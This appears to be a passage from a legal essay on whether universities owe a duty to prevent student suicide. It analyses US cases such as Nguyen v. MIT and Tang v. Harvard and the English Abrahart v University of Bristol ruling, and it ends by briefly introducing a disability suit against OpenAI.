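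Calling the parents was probably easiest in Iowa, where the university already had a policy of doing so. Jain refused consent, but the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, which generally bars colleges from releasing a student's records without consent, has an exception for emergencies that threaten health or safety. The exception allows a college to tell the appropriate people but does not require it to. The Iowa justices therefore doubted that a university could be liable for not using the exception, but they did not decide the point because the family had not raised it in the trial court.

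Allegheny told Inside Higher Ed that the Act prohibited it from sharing Mahoney's records with his parents. That overstates the law, at least in an emergency. According to Lake and Tribbensee, state medical privacy laws govern counseling records, and professional codes also allow disclosure to prevent serious harm. A better reason for not calling was that the psychiatrist who had just examined Mahoney had not recommended it. At MIT, Shin's parents already knew about her hospital stay and self-injury, which would have made it harder to prove that another call would have saved her.

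### Whether foreseeing a suicide is enough

Dyer argues that *Schieszler* and *Shin* get the law backwards. If foreseeing a suicide creates a special relationship, and a special relationship creates a duty, the exception leaves little of the general rule that there is no duty to rescue. The same reasoning would make a roommate, coach or friend liable, since they often know more about the student than a dean does.

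Dyer argues that judges should weigh all the usual policy factors before finding a special relationship. Both judges quoted precedents that listed some of these factors, such as the burden on the defendant, but relied on foreseeability alone. Dyer thinks the other factors favor the colleges, because their students are adults with a right to privacy, and deans and resident assistants have little training in judging suicide risk. *Mullins* required locks and guards against intruders, which a college can readily provide without prying into anyone's life.

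Dyer also doubts that anybody can reliably foresee a suicide. According to the American Psychiatric Association's guidelines, 5.6 percent of Americans have suicidal thoughts, 0.7 percent attempt suicide, and 0.01 percent die by suicide, or about one death for every 560 people with such thoughts. These figures are a good argument against a duty triggered by suicidal ideation. They are much less persuasive for Shin, who had made two threats in two days, or Frentzel, who had put his intention in writing. But a psychiatrist examined Shin two days before her fatal injuries and sent her home, so a librarian could hardly have been expected to judge the risk better.

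Dyer would use the undertaking rule instead of a special relationship. Suppose a dean and a resident assistant learn that a student is suicidal and promise to arrange an appointment with a psychologist. They book one several weeks away, and the student stops looking for help elsewhere and dies before the appointment. They would be liable for any deterioration the delay caused, but they would not be liable if they had known of the danger and done nothing.

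Dyer expects this rule to remove any reason for staff to avoid learning about students' problems, because liability would depend on how well they carried out the college's program. But the rule may also give colleges a reason to offer no program, since a college without a program cannot be liable for running one carelessly.

Lake and Tribbensee had made the opposing case in 2002, before *Shin*. They agree that a college cannot watch students closely enough to prevent every suicide, but they distinguish a duty to prevent suicide from a duty to notify someone who might be able to help. Courts developed the old limits on liability for defendants who would have had to physically stop the act, and a phone call is a much lighter burden. It also requires less certainty about the danger than confining someone in a hospital does. In a 1991 case about a 13-year-old, Maryland's highest court drew the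 same distinction between failing to pass on a warning and failing to exercise custody. When a student has confided in a resident assistant, as Jain did, calling someone does not breach a therapist's confidentiality.

This answers Dyer's point about burden well, but it only partly explains why a dean should have a duty that a roommate does not. Lake and Tribbensee rely on the college's role in guiding new students through a difficult transition and on its published commitments to their welfare. Those arguments apply better to an 18-year-old in a dormitory than to a graduate student living in the city, and they apply even less well to an adult using a chatbot.

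Lake and Tribbensee also accepted that calling a parent can do harm, because the parent may be contributing to the student's distress, so they said staff should consult clinicians first. A family would still have to show that the call would have made a substantial difference. They therefore expected colleges to keep winning most of these cases, with courts finding that the college had taken reasonable care or had not caused the death. They thought *Jain* itself could have come out the same way, since the staff had arguably acted reasonably.

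Massie's proposal would answer part of Dyer's objection by limiting the duty to administrators who have actual knowledge that a student is seriously suicidal. They would then have to take reasonable measures, including telling the family. A roommate might have the same knowledge, but Massie points out that the Restatement (Third) lists schools and their students among its special relationships.

### The incentive to send students away

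After *Shin*, college lawyers and counselors worried about what staff would do to protect themselves from lawsuits. Cornell, Brown and Stanford organized support for MIT's appeal. The director of Cornell's counseling service told The Cornell Daily Sun (*C.U. Backs MIT in Suicide Suit*, 2006) that staff might begin to ask, "Will I even bother to help this student" if it could lead to a lawsuit. In their brief, the colleges also warned that administrators might press for a student's involuntary hospitalization against the judgment of the clinicians treating them.

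A college can also send the student home. In *Taking responsibility for student suicide*, a column in the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, Gutman (2006) observed that administrators may find it legally safer to dismiss a student who threatens suicide than to keep working with them. George Washington University had recently drawn criticism for treating a possibly suicidal student as a disciplinary case. A college is least responsible for students who are off campus, but removing them may also cut them off from friends and from the clinicians who know them. A chatbot provider could similarly close the account of anyone who mentions suicide, with much less effort.

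Even Lake and Tribbensee, who wanted colleges to do more for these students, wondered whether Jain would still be alive if the university had sent him home at the first sign of trouble. In the same article, they advised colleges never to act on a student's actual or perceived disability, and to consider only the student's behavior and an assessment of the risk.

That advice is close to the disability-rights objection. Federal law generally forbids colleges to exclude students because of a disability, and a serious mental illness can be one. A rule that removes everyone who admits to suicidal thoughts treats illness as misconduct, whether or not the student could safely stay. Massie discusses colleges' resulting complaint that they are in a "double bind," liable whatever they do. The objection still allows a leave of absence for a student who cannot safely remain, but only after the college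 has looked at that student's situation.

Automatic removal may also make students less safe by teaching them to hide their symptoms. Dyer cites experts who fear that forced leave discourages other students from asking for help and their friends from reporting concerns. After Columbia University made a student with bipolar disorder take leave during her freshman year, she said she was "so scared about screwing up" and being sent home again.

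## Nguyen v. MIT and Tang v. Harvard: a limited duty triggered by knowledge

The settlement with Elizabeth Shin's family left open whether a dean or professor in Massachusetts could owe a duty to a suicidal student. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court answered that question in 2018 in *Nguyen*, a suit over the death of another MIT student. It held that a university sometimes has such a duty, depending on what it actually knows about the student, but that MIT had owed none to Han Nguyen. Four years later, a trial judge applied that rule in *Tang*, concluded that Harvard had owed a duty to one of its students, and had to decide how much the college should have done for him.

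### What MIT knew about Han Nguyen

Nguyen began a doctorate in marketing at MIT's Sloan School of Management in September 2006. He had a long history of depression and had attempted suicide twice as an undergraduate at another university, in December 2002 and April 2005. He lived off campus and was 25 when he died. Between July 2006 and May 2009 he saw at least nine private mental health professionals, who recorded more than ninety visits. None of them thought he was at imminent risk of suicide. The last one saw him five days before his death and booked another appointment for June 18.

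MIT's own staff saw much less of him. In May 2007 he told the doctoral program's coordinator that he was failing his exams although he knew the material. She sent him to the disability office, whose accommodations he declined, and then to MIT's mental health service. He told a psychologist there about the two attempts but denied any current suicidal thoughts, and he later told her he had arranged treatment elsewhere. He complained to the coordinator that the psychologist had "proceeded to turn me into a mental patient."

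That September Nguyen met twice with David Randall, an assistant dean who was a licensed psychologist but was not treating him. Nguyen told Randall about his suicide attempts and frequent suicidal thoughts but said he had no specific plan. He gave Randall permission to call his psychiatrist and then withdrew it, asking to keep his depression separate from his academic problems. By then Randall had left the psychiatrist a message. When the psychiatrist called back, he could not confirm that Nguyen was his patient, but he listened to Randall's concerns. Randall wrote to Nguyen that he would still like to meet. Nguyen did not reply, and the two had no further contact.

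Nguyen's professors knew about his insomnia and exam anxiety but not about his depression or his suicide attempts. Birger Wernerfelt, who headed the doctoral program in marketing, rearranged his general exams to reduce the pressure on him. When the faculty met in January 2009 to decide whether Nguyen had passed, Wernerfelt argued for passing him and warned that they might otherwise end up with "blood on their hands." They passed him, and Wernerfelt advised him to leave with a master's degree.

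On June 2, 2009, Nguyen emailed the researcher in charge of his new summer project, objecting to how the man had spoken to him. Wernerfelt thought the email was out of place and told Nguyen so in a phone call of about eight minutes. Nguyen died by suicide shortly after the call. Wernerfelt, who did not yet know of the death, wrote to a colleague that he had read Nguyen "the riot act." That afternoon another colleague wrote to Wernerfelt, "I know you were worried about suicide," but later testified that Wernerfelt had spoken only of serious consequences.

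Nguyen's father sued MIT, Randall, Wernerfelt and another professor in 2011. The family's lawyer argued that faculty members had warned of a suicide risk as early as 2008, Scientific American reported, while MIT said that a ruling against it would transform the relationship between faculty and students and make unreasonable demands on people who were not clinicians. MIT's lawyers also said that no state supreme court had ever found that colleges have a duty to prevent suicide, according to Claims Journal (2017). Eighteen colleges and universities, Harvard among them, filed a brief on MIT's side. The trial judge had already ruled for MIT. As Goodwin's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Describes Legal Duty For University Suicide Prevention Efforts* (2018) explains, he found that nobody could have foreseen the suicide and that the defendants therefore had no duty to prevent it. (Goodwin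 is the law firm that represented MIT.)

### The factors the justices weighed

The justices called the Restatement (Third)'s entry for schools "the beginning and not the end of the analysis," because schools range from elementary to graduate level and the Restatement's list was not written with suicide in mind. They asked whether preventing suicide falls within a university's relationship with its students, using factors taken partly from Massie's article.

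The most important factor was foreseeability. The university must have been able to foresee both that people would expect it to protect the student and that the student would come to harm if it did nothing. This partly answers Dyer's complaint that a duty based on foreseeability would also bind roommates and friends, because people expect much less of a roommate than of a dean, even if the roommate can anticipate the harm just as well.

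Another factor was whether the student reasonably relied on the university in a way that kept other people from helping. The justices thought universities could foresee such reliance, at least by students who live in dormitories or away from their parents, and that universities are "in the best, if not the only, position to assist." MIT was plainly not in that position with Nguyen, who had nine other people to turn to.

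The justices considered how certain the harm was, how grave it would be and how heavy a burden preventing it would impose. They cited Judge Learned Hand's formula from a 1947 case, under which a defendant is liable for not taking a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. They put no numbers into it, but a survey cited in a footnote shows how it might work. In 2017, 10.3 percent of students at 92 colleges reported having seriously considered suicide in the previous year, and 1.5 percent reported an attempt. At a university with 10,000 students, those rates would mean about 1,030 students who had considered suicide and 150 who had attempted it. The loss is a life in either group, but the probability is higher among students who have attempted suicide. The university also has far fewer of them to follow up with,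 so the case for requiring action is much stronger for them.

The justices conceded that the burden was "not insubstantial" but weighed it against the tuition that universities collect, which also met another factor, the defendant's financial benefit from the relationship. On moral blame, they thought society already condemns a university that knows it could save a young person's life and does nothing. They listed the final factor, social policy about who should bear the economic cost of the loss, but did not discuss it separately. They said more about privacy and independence. Adult students have a right to make their own decisions about mental health care, and nobody had argued for a return to in loco parentis.

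Some of these factors support a duty to a first-year student in a dormitory much better than a duty to a doctoral student with an apartment in the city. The justices mentioned Nguyen's age and where he lived among their reasons for ruling against his father, but their rule covers every student.

### When the duty arises

A university must take reasonable measures to prevent a student's suicide if it has actual knowledge that the student attempted suicide while enrolled or recently before enrolling, or that the student has stated a plan or intention to end their life.

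Actual knowledge is a stricter condition than the one courts usually apply to jailers, who can be liable if they had reason to know that a prisoner was suicidal. A student's family cannot win by showing that a more perceptive dean would have realized the student was suicidal. The justices wrote that staff without clinical training cannot be expected to discern intentions that a student has not expressed.

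Suicidal ideation does not create the duty, even if the student talks about it, because so many students have such thoughts. To distinguish thoughts from intentions, the justices pointed to the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which grades suicidal ideation in five levels. The lowest three range from a wish to be dead to thoughts about a method without any intention of acting on them. At level 4, a person has active thoughts of suicide and some intent to act but no specific plan. At level 5, the person also has a plan that is at least partly worked out. The justices considered levels 4 and 5 informative about what counts as a stated plan or intention. A student who says they mean to act therefore triggers the duty even if they have no plan.

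| What university staff actually know | Does *Nguyen* create a duty? |
|---|---|
| The student seems depressed, or a professor is worried | No |
| The student has suicidal thoughts but has stated no plan or intention | No |
| The student says they intend to act but has no specific plan (level 4) | Yes |
| The student says they have a plan and intend to carry it out (level 5) | Yes |
| The student attempted suicide while enrolled or recently before | Yes |
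| The student's only attempts were well over a year before enrolling | No |

Nguyen's more recent suicide attempt was about 17 months before he enrolled. The justices ruled that this was not recent but did not say how recent an attempt must be. Randall knew about the attempts and the suicidal thoughts, but Nguyen had told him he had no plan to kill himself. The justices added that even if a duty had arisen in 2007, Randall had fulfilled it by encouraging Nguyen to get help, trying to stay in touch, and leaving him in the care of the professionals he had chosen.

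The professors' knowledge was the more contested issue. The justices read "blood on their hands" as a metaphor Wernerfelt had used to persuade colleagues to pass a student. His worries were not based on anything Nguyen had said or done, or on information from clinicians. If Nguyen's own therapists saw no imminent danger, a marketing professor could hardly have seen it. This reasoning seems fair to Wernerfelt, whose efforts to go easy on a struggling student were used as evidence against him. A rule that covered what staff should have known would discourage professors from making such allowances, or at least from writing down why.

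The family also argued that the phone call had set off an uncontrollable impulse in Nguyen. The justices rejected this argument because he had not first suffered a physical injury, without deciding what effect the call had.

### What the university must then do

Once the duty arises, a university with a suicide prevention protocol must follow it. If it has no protocol, the employee who learned of the attempt or the stated plan must contact the officials who can help the student get clinical care. If the student refuses care, the university must notify the student's emergency contact. In an emergency, it must call the police, the fire department or medical services. A university that takes reasonable measures for its situation has met its duty, whatever happens to the student.

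The emergency contact is often a parent but need not be. The justices noted that a student may have said their family is part of the problem, and cited a survey of 1,455 students in which a fifth of those with suicidal thoughts named parental problems as a contributing cause.

Under this rule the University of Iowa would have owed a duty to Sanjay Jain from the night he told the resident assistants what he was doing. The staff would have had to reach someone who could arrange care, but nobody told the dean of students. Jain's father might still have lost, because Jain had promised to get counseling and the staff had urged him to go.

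The duty can also end, and the justices gave the example of medical professionals concluding that a student "is no longer a suicide risk" and needs no further care or counseling. The limits on the duty apply only to nonclinical staff. University psychiatrists and counselors must meet the standards of their own professions, as they would anywhere else.

The father also argued that MIT had undertaken to protect Nguyen by offering mental health services. The justices rejected this argument because Nguyen had not relied on the services and they had not increased his risk. They contrasted Nguyen with the students at Pine Manor, who had relied on the college's guards. They also held that MIT's general descriptions of its services did not create a contract.

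The court also refused to let the father add MIT's former chancellor to the suit. The chancellor had overseen a mental health task force, and MIT had not yet carried out several of its key recommendations when Nguyen died. But the chancellor knew nothing about Nguyen personally. Because the duty depends on knowledge about a particular student, it does little for families who believe that the whole system was poor.

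### Harvard and Luke Tang

Luke Tang's family could easily show that Harvard knew of his suicide attempt. On April 21, 2015, near the end of his first year, Tang told a psychologist at the university's health service that he had attempted suicide on campus about two weeks before. He said he had lost his religious faith and did not think he was depressed. A university social worker saw him the next day, arranged for him to enter McLean Hospital, a psychiatric hospital, and called his father.

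Tang spent a week at McLean. He consistently said that he was no longer suicidal and wanted to go back to school. The hospital discharged him on April 29 with a recommendation for outpatient therapy. Harvard then required him to sign a "care contract," a letter that made his enrollment and dormitory housing depend on staying in treatment. He saw a pastoral counselor once in early May, did not feel a connection, and spent the summer in China.

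Caitlin Casey, the dean of the house where he would live as a sophomore, put him in a room near her own apartment and made herself his academic adviser so he would have to meet with her. On September 2 she asked whether he felt suicidal, and he said no. He called the attempt an aberration and said he was looking for a therapist through the university. A week later she reminded him by email that the contract was still in force. He died by suicide on September 12. The family's complaint alleged that he had received no counseling since mid-May.

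His father sued Harvard, two deans and several others in 2018. Harvard asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had done what *Nguyen* required. Franklin reports in *Court Denies Harvard's Motion to Dismiss 2018 Wrongful Death Suit* that Judge Michael Ricciuti refused in September 2019. Ricciuti wrote that Harvard's reading of *Nguyen* "cannot be correct" because it reduced the ruling to a "check-box." The duty would end as soon as a university had a protocol, arranged care or called an emergency contact, "regardless of how well or poorly the university fulfills its duty."

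A different judge, Brent Tingle, then took up the case with the full evidence before him. By a hearing in November 2022, both sides agreed that Harvard had owed Tang a duty and disputed only whether Harvard had breached it, according to The Harvard Crimson (2022). On December 20, Tingle ruled for Harvard and the two deans, Casey and Catherine Shapiro. Judges usually leave breach to a jury, but in the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Decision and Order on the Motion for Summary Judgment of the Defendants*, he reasoned that *Nguyen* is a rare negligence case that also specifies how a defendant satisfies the duty.

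In Tingle's view, Harvard satisfied this duty within about a day. Its psychologist asked Tang about any current suicide plan and arranged for him to come in. The social worker sent him to a hospital and told his father, even though Tang had not refused care. Witnesses from Harvard disagreed over whether the college had a formal suicide prevention protocol in 2015, but Tingle thought this made no difference because Harvard had done what *Nguyen* requires of a university without one.

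Tingle said in a footnote that his ruling was consistent with Ricciuti's. A university could still breach its duty if its protocol was clearly inadequate or if there was a real dispute about whether staff had followed it, but the evidence had now settled those points in Harvard's favor. The quality of a university's response can therefore still matter, but only if it is much worse than Harvard's.

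Tang's father argued that the duty should last until his son graduated or a qualified clinician decided he no longer needed care. Tingle rejected this. The hospital had judged Tang safe to leave, he had made no further known attempt, and he had told everyone who asked that he was not suicidal. A continuing duty would force deans to look for hidden intentions and to decide what treatment an adult needed.

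The father's reading had some support in *Nguyen*, however. The justices' example of how the duty ends involved professionals who thought the student needed no further care, whereas the hospital had recommended further care for Tang. Tingle's better argument was that the duty requires a university to arrange care, or to tell someone if the student refuses it, but not to make sure the student keeps going to therapy.

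### The care contract

Tang's family argued that even if Harvard otherwise had no duty to keep him in treatment, it undertook one by contract when it made treatment a condition of enrollment. Tingle held that Harvard had set a rule, much as colleges require a struggling student to keep up a certain grade average, and had not agreed to provide Tang with any service. Tang could choose his own therapist, and he made his own appointments.

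Tingle also considered what colleges would do if such a contract made them liable. They might refuse to let students stay after a suicide attempt, or stop trying to get them into therapy, and either could harm the students. College lawyers had raised the same worry about incentives after *Shin*, but here a judge used it to protect a college that had kept the student enrolled.

The comparison with grades is not wholly convincing. Harvard wrote the contract to keep Tang safe after he had tried to end his life. Someone who sees such a contract may well assume that the college will check whether the student complies, and a parent may worry less as a result. The family would still have needed to prove reliance or an increased risk. Tingle did not decide that question, but he noted that Tang had not seen any need for therapy.

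At the 2024 trial, a witness for the family criticized the contract on different grounds, saying that Harvard was "merging an academic contract with a safety plan," The Harvard Crimson reported. A safety plan lists ways of coping and people to call. A student who could lose a dormitory room by missing therapy has a reason to tell a dean that all is well. Nothing in the record establishes that this is why Tang said so.

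### The trial of the case manager

Melanie Northrop was a licensed clinical social worker who managed the cases of Harvard students in psychiatric hospitals. The claim against her was governed by the standards of her profession, and Judge Tingle let it go to trial. Teichholtz (2022) reported in *Judge Allows Suit Against CAMHS Employee Over 2015 Student Suicide* that the judge found the parties disagreed about material facts, including whether Tang had received continuous care at the end of the school year and after he came back.

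The suit accused Northrop of helping to write a contract that did not keep Tang reasonably safe and of failing to enforce it. She had met him three times in the spring and reminded him that he had agreed to be in counseling. Her lawyers told the jury that he had chosen not to get treatment. The trial began on April 9, 2024, with eight days of testimony. The jurors deliberated for more than ten hours and found that Northrop was not negligent, according to Amponsah and Kim in *Jury Finds CAMHS Employee Melanie Northrop Not Negligent in 2015 Student Suicide*. The family had asked for $22 million.

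The same article says that the family appealed the dismissal of the claims against Harvard and the deans in January 2023 and had 30 days to appeal the verdict. No appellate ruling appears to have followed, so Tingle's account of how a college satisfies the duty is still one trial judge's view, and other judges need not follow it.

The result resembles the one at Allegheny College, where the deans also left the case before trial and a jury cleared the counselor. A clinician is held to the more demanding standard and so is more likely to face a jury.

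### Courts outside Massachusetts

No court in another state appears to have adopted or rejected the *Nguyen* rule. Even in Massachusetts, few cases have applied it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) described the Harvard judgment as much-needed guidance on the duty's scope and duration. A court elsewhere could treat the rule as a sensible compromise, or could follow Iowa and find no duty. Troutman Pepper, another law firm, warned at the time in *Dissecting the Massachusetts Ruling Recognizing a Duty for Higher Education Institutions* that other states might not follow a ruling that departed from most earlier ones.

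Courts have been more willing to accept such relationships when someone else threatens the student. SUNY told its members in 2020 that courts in several states had begun to allow negligence claims over foreseeable harm in places and programs that a college controls. Those cases resemble *Mullins* more than *Nguyen*, because the college can make the place safer.

A suit against Stanford came close to testing the question in California. Katie Meyer, a 22-year-old senior and captain of the women's soccer team, died by suicide in her dormitory room in 2022. Her parents alleged that Stanford had emailed her that evening about a disciplinary charge that put her degree on hold, and that nobody checked on her after she replied that she was "shocked and distraught." Stanford denied responsibility and said its emails had included contact details for a dean on call. In 2023 a trial judge dismissed six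 of the eight claims, including those based on Stanford's assurances to parents, which he found too vague to form a contract. *Judge throws out a large part of the lawsuit* (Goodman, 2023) reports that the wrongful death claim survived, but its account of the ruling does not mention *Nguyen*.

On the facts as reported, Meyer had stated no plan or intention and would have had no claim under either Massachusetts trigger. But her parents' main complaint concerned something Stanford did, so it was closer to a claim of risk creation than to one of failure to rescue. The rule in *Nguyen* was not designed for risk-creation claims. Stanford and the family settled in January 2026, and the settlement included a new program on the mental health of student athletes (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford settles lawsuit with family of Katie Meyer, announces reforms*, 2026). No jury decided whether the notice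 caused her death or whether anyone should have checked on her.

*Preventing Student Suicide* (2023), an essay in the *Journal of Tort Law*, describes *Nguyen* as a typical small step in the common law that allows liability but keeps it narrow by requiring actual knowledge. The essay concludes that it is too early to tell whether that limit will last.

### Not asking and not telling

A duty that depends on knowledge may give a college a reason not to find out whether a student is suicidal. Suppose a student tells a resident assistant that they see no reason to go on. The student has not stated a plan or intention, so the university has no duty. If the resident assistant asks whether the student is thinking of acting on those feelings and the student says yes, the university has a duty. The levels of the Columbia scale depend on people's answers to its questions, but under *Nguyen*, nobody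 without a clinical role has to ask those questions.

The incentive not to ask is probably weak, because the duty is easy to satisfy. An assistant who learns of a plan has to pass it on to the right office, and a university that has done this is in a strong position in court. Goodwin expected judges to defer to universities that follow their own protocols. *Tang* adds to that protection, since Harvard did much that the law did not require and none of it counted against the college. For a university worried about lawsuits, a working protocol is a better defense than ignorance, because staff will sometimes hear of a plan whether they ask or not.

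The incentive could grow if colleges use software to identify students at risk. In *The Mental Health Crisis on Campus*, a law review article, Grey (2023) examines universities that use artificial intelligence to detect signs of mental illness among students, and warns that adopting such systems may create new duties to protect students. A college that scans thousands of messages will find many more stated plans than one that waits for a student to confide in someone. The justices wrote about an "employee who learns" of a plan, so it is unclear whether an alert that nobody has read would count as actual knowledge. If it would, a college would need enough staff to read every alert and might decide not to install the system.

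Grey doubts that colleges can safely avoid the technology forever. Once most of them use it, courts may treat it as part of reasonable care. That would be hard to reconcile with *Nguyen*, under which reasonable care becomes an issue only after the university knows of the danger. But in *Mullins* the common practice of colleges helped create the duty itself, and that could happen again.

The rule does little to protect students who hide their intentions. Nguyen denied his to his clinicians, and Tang denied his to every Harvard employee who asked after he left the hospital. The trigger based on a past attempt helps because it does not depend on what the student says afterward. Harvard owed Tang a duty even though he insisted he was fine. But if the duty ends when the hospital discharges the student, it covers only the days when clinicians are already watching. A longer duty, such as checking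 at the start of the next term that the student has a therapist, would be a fairly light burden and would not require anyone to detect a lie. Casey did nearly that for Tang without any legal obligation, and it did not save him, so a family would still have trouble proving causation.

Friends may know what a student has hidden from the staff, and *Nguyen* is ambiguous about whether a friend's report can trigger the duty. The rule covers a university's knowledge of a student's stated plans and does not say that the student must have told the university. But in applying it, the justices stressed that Nguyen had never communicated such a plan to any MIT employee. Tingle wrote that Casey had received no triggering information "from Luke or anyone else," which suggests that a friend's report, like the one in *Shin*, would be enough.

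## Abrahart v University of Bristol: disability law in place of a duty of care

In 2022 an English court ordered the University of Bristol to pay damages over the death by suicide of Natasha Abrahart, a 20-year-old physics student, even though it ruled that the university owed her no duty of care. Abrahart had depression and social anxiety disorder and could barely speak in oral assessments. Her father won under the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main anti-discrimination law, because the university kept requiring those assessments.

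### What the university knew

Abrahart's first year went normally. In her second, she took a compulsory laboratory module in which staff questioned students for up to 25 minutes after each of five experiments. According to the County Court at Bristol's judgment in *Abrahart v University of Bristol* (2022), she did not answer any questions at the first interview, on October 24, 2017. She scored 8 out of 20, although her other work on the experiment was satisfactory.

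The module's director, Chris Bell, wrote to her the next day and offered to rearrange the interview. She did poorly again, then missed the next three interviews and scored zero for each. In December she met Adrian Barnes, the senior tutor, who noted what looked like "panic and anxiety issues" with the interview format. He asked her to see a doctor or a counselor. In January Bell told Barnes that he did not want to adapt the procedure without an official reason.

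On February 13, 2018, Barnes recorded that this seemed a "genuine case of some form of social anxiety" and contacted the university's Disability Services for her. The office emailed her once and did not try again when she did not reply. Judge Ralton, who heard the case, thought it illogical to refer a student to more strangers when she could not talk to strangers.

A week later a flatmate emailed Barbara Perks, the physics school's student administration manager, in Abrahart's name. The email said that Abrahart had suicidal thoughts and had "to a certain degree attempted it." Perks went with her to the student health service that day, and a doctor referred her to a crisis team. But Perks did not tell Barnes or Abrahart's personal tutor about the attempt. In March Perks suggested alternatives to the interviews, such as a scripted discussion, and sent Abrahart an extenuating circumstances form,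 which needed a doctor's letter.

The university never changed how it marked Natasha Abrahart. By late April she had 27.4 percent in a module with a pass mark of 40, according to the High Court ruling on the university's appeal, *University Of Bristol v Dr Robert Abrahart* (Linden, 2024). The last big assessment was a group presentation in a 329-seat lecture theater. Perks told her that she did not have to speak, but the marking criteria stayed the same. She died on April 30, the day of the presentation.

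### Why the negligence claim failed

Judge Ralton found no statute or precedent that gave universities a general duty to protect students' wellbeing. Lawyers for Natasha Abrahart's father argued that Bristol had assumed responsibility (the English counterpart of an undertaking in US law) for her health by offering welfare and learning support. Ralton replied that, on that argument, anyone who offered help with a problem would have a duty to protect people from it in the first place.

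English negligence law has much the same no-rescue rule as American law, with similar exceptions. Ralton treated the case as one about a failure to act. Abrahart was not in the university's care or control as a schoolchild or prisoner would be, so none of the exceptions applied.

That classification is open to doubt. Ralton also said that if there had been a duty, the main breach would have been "continuing to require Natasha to give interviews" and marking her down when she could not. Both were things the university did. The medical experts on both sides accepted that oral assessment was the primary stressor in her illness, so a claim that the university created the risk looks stronger than Ralton allowed.

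Ralton's other reason was that the Equality Act already protected Abrahart as a disabled student, so a further duty would not be "fair, just and reasonable." This leaves a gap for students the Act does not cover. A disability under the Act must have a substantial adverse effect that has lasted, or could well last, at least 12 months. A student in a sudden crisis after a bereavement might not qualify.

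Her father challenged the negligence ruling in the High Court. Mr Justice Linden thought the arguments had a real prospect of success but declined to decide them, because the damages would stand under the Equality Act anyway and the question could affect many other institutions. He also doubted that counsel had fully argued the point and expected that recognizing a duty would lead to a retrial. In October 2023, a county court in London had held that the Royal Welsh College of Music and Drama did owe a duty of care on the facts of another case. The question therefore remains open in England.

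### How the duty to make adjustments works

The Equality Act requires universities to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students. A court applying this duty works through three questions:

1. What rule or practice does the student complain about? Here it was the requirement to be assessed orally, including the format and the venue.
2. Does it put a disabled student at a substantial disadvantage compared with students who are not disabled? "Substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. Bristol conceded this.
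3. What steps would it be reasonable to take to avoid the disadvantage? Her father proposed written questions in advance, a smaller venue, assessment without her peers present, or no oral assessment at all.

An adjustment can be reasonable even if it would only reduce the disadvantage, not remove it. Once the claimant has pointed to an adjustment that seems reasonable, the university must prove that it was not.

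The Act exempts "competence standards," meaning the standards a university uses to measure ability. A language department, for example, need not pass a student who cannot reach the required level of French. Bristol argued that explaining results aloud is a core skill for a physicist, but only one of the degree's 31 intended learning outcomes concerned spoken presentation, and the university had not assigned it to this module. None of the 13 marking criteria for the experiments rewarded spoken delivery. The interviews tested whether students understood their experiments, and Abrahart could have shown that understanding in writing.

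The duty is also anticipatory. In education, Parliament wrote it to cover disabled students generally, so a university has to consider common barriers before a particular student meets them. Linden held that the duty can exist even if the university neither knows nor should know that the student is disabled. What the university knew still matters when a court decides which steps were reasonable, and the university doesn't have to foresee every individual need. But anxiety about presentations was a common difficulty, and Barnes testified that many of the university's students had it.

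Abrahart also did not have to ask for a particular change. The university's main defense was that it could not fairly alter an assessment without medical evidence or a formal support plan, and that she had not engaged with the process for getting one. Ralton found that she had not engaged because of her disability. Linden agreed that procedure and evidence usually matter, but wrote that "what a disabled person says and/or does is evidence," and that this evidence may be enough in an urgent or severe case.

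Her father also won two related claims, for indirect discrimination and for treating her unfavorably because of something that arose from her disability. The second claim does depend on knowledge, and Linden moved the date on which the university knew enough from October 2017 to February 13, 2018. The award of £50,000 for about six months of psychiatric injury and distress stayed the same.

Under the *Nguyen* rule, Bristol's duty would have begun only on February 20, when the university learned of a suicide attempt, and Perks would probably have satisfied that duty by taking Abrahart to a clinic the same day. The English disability duty already covered the interviews months earlier, and the university could have met it without anyone judging her risk of suicide. Ralton added that her father had to prove only that some psychiatric injury was foreseeable, not that suicide was.

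The English duty is also narrower because it governs how an institution delivers its service, so it offers little to a student whose crisis is unrelated to the course. If Abrahart had coped well with interviews and told Perks that she planned to end her life because of a family quarrel, an adjustment to the physics module would have been irrelevant.

### The campaign for a statutory duty

Bereaved families, including the Abraharts, have asked Parliament to write a duty of care into law. Their petition gathered 128,000 signatures and led to a debate in June 2023, according to Westminster Brief's *Universities* (2026). The petitioners pointed out that universities already owe a duty of care to their staff and to students under 18.

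The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the Department for Education called a statutory duty disproportionate. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Bereaved families voice concern at inadequate government statement*, the department also maintained that universities already had a duty to "not cause harm to their students through the university's own actions." Robert Abrahart, Natasha's father, objected that the judge in the case had refused to recognize a duty of care. The duty the department described would arguably have covered Bristol's interviews, which were the university's own actions. Abrahart later complained in *There’s nothing certain about the circumstances when a duty of care applies* that the government had quietly revised its definition.

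A national review of student suicides followed in May 2025, and MPs debated the duty again on January 13, 2026. Wonkhe's *Parliament has debated a statutory duty of care again* reports that Mary Kelly Foy, a Labour MP, argued that a statutory duty need not mean monitoring students as a parent would. She wanted a professional standard like the one people expect from an employer. Such a standard could also reassure staff that they may call a student's emergency contact without breaking data protection law. Bristol's policy already let student services staff break confidentiality for a student at risk of self-harm, but they still seemed worried about sharing what they knew.

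*We've been here before* (2026), an essay from the higher education think tank HEPI, compares the proposed statutory duty of care to compulsory seatbelts, which changed habits when voluntary advice had not. The comparison gives the campaign only limited support, because a seatbelt law specifies exactly what people must do, whereas a general duty of care leaves the courts to decide what it requires. Roberts, in *Parliament's latest debate on duty of care*, saw no agreement among MPs that a statutory duty was the right tool, but did see a shared concern that the existing rules were unclear.

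England still had no statutory duty of care for adult students in May 2026. In February, Josh MacAlister, the minister responsible, said the department had weighed official statistics, coroners' reports and case reviews in considering why universities' support for students at risk varies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universities* (2026). Parallel Parliament also reports that when another MP asked in May whether the department had compared other sectors that have statutory duties, MacAlister cited the obligations universities already have.

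### A disability argument against OpenAI

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 1, 2026. His lawyers call it the first complaint to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*).

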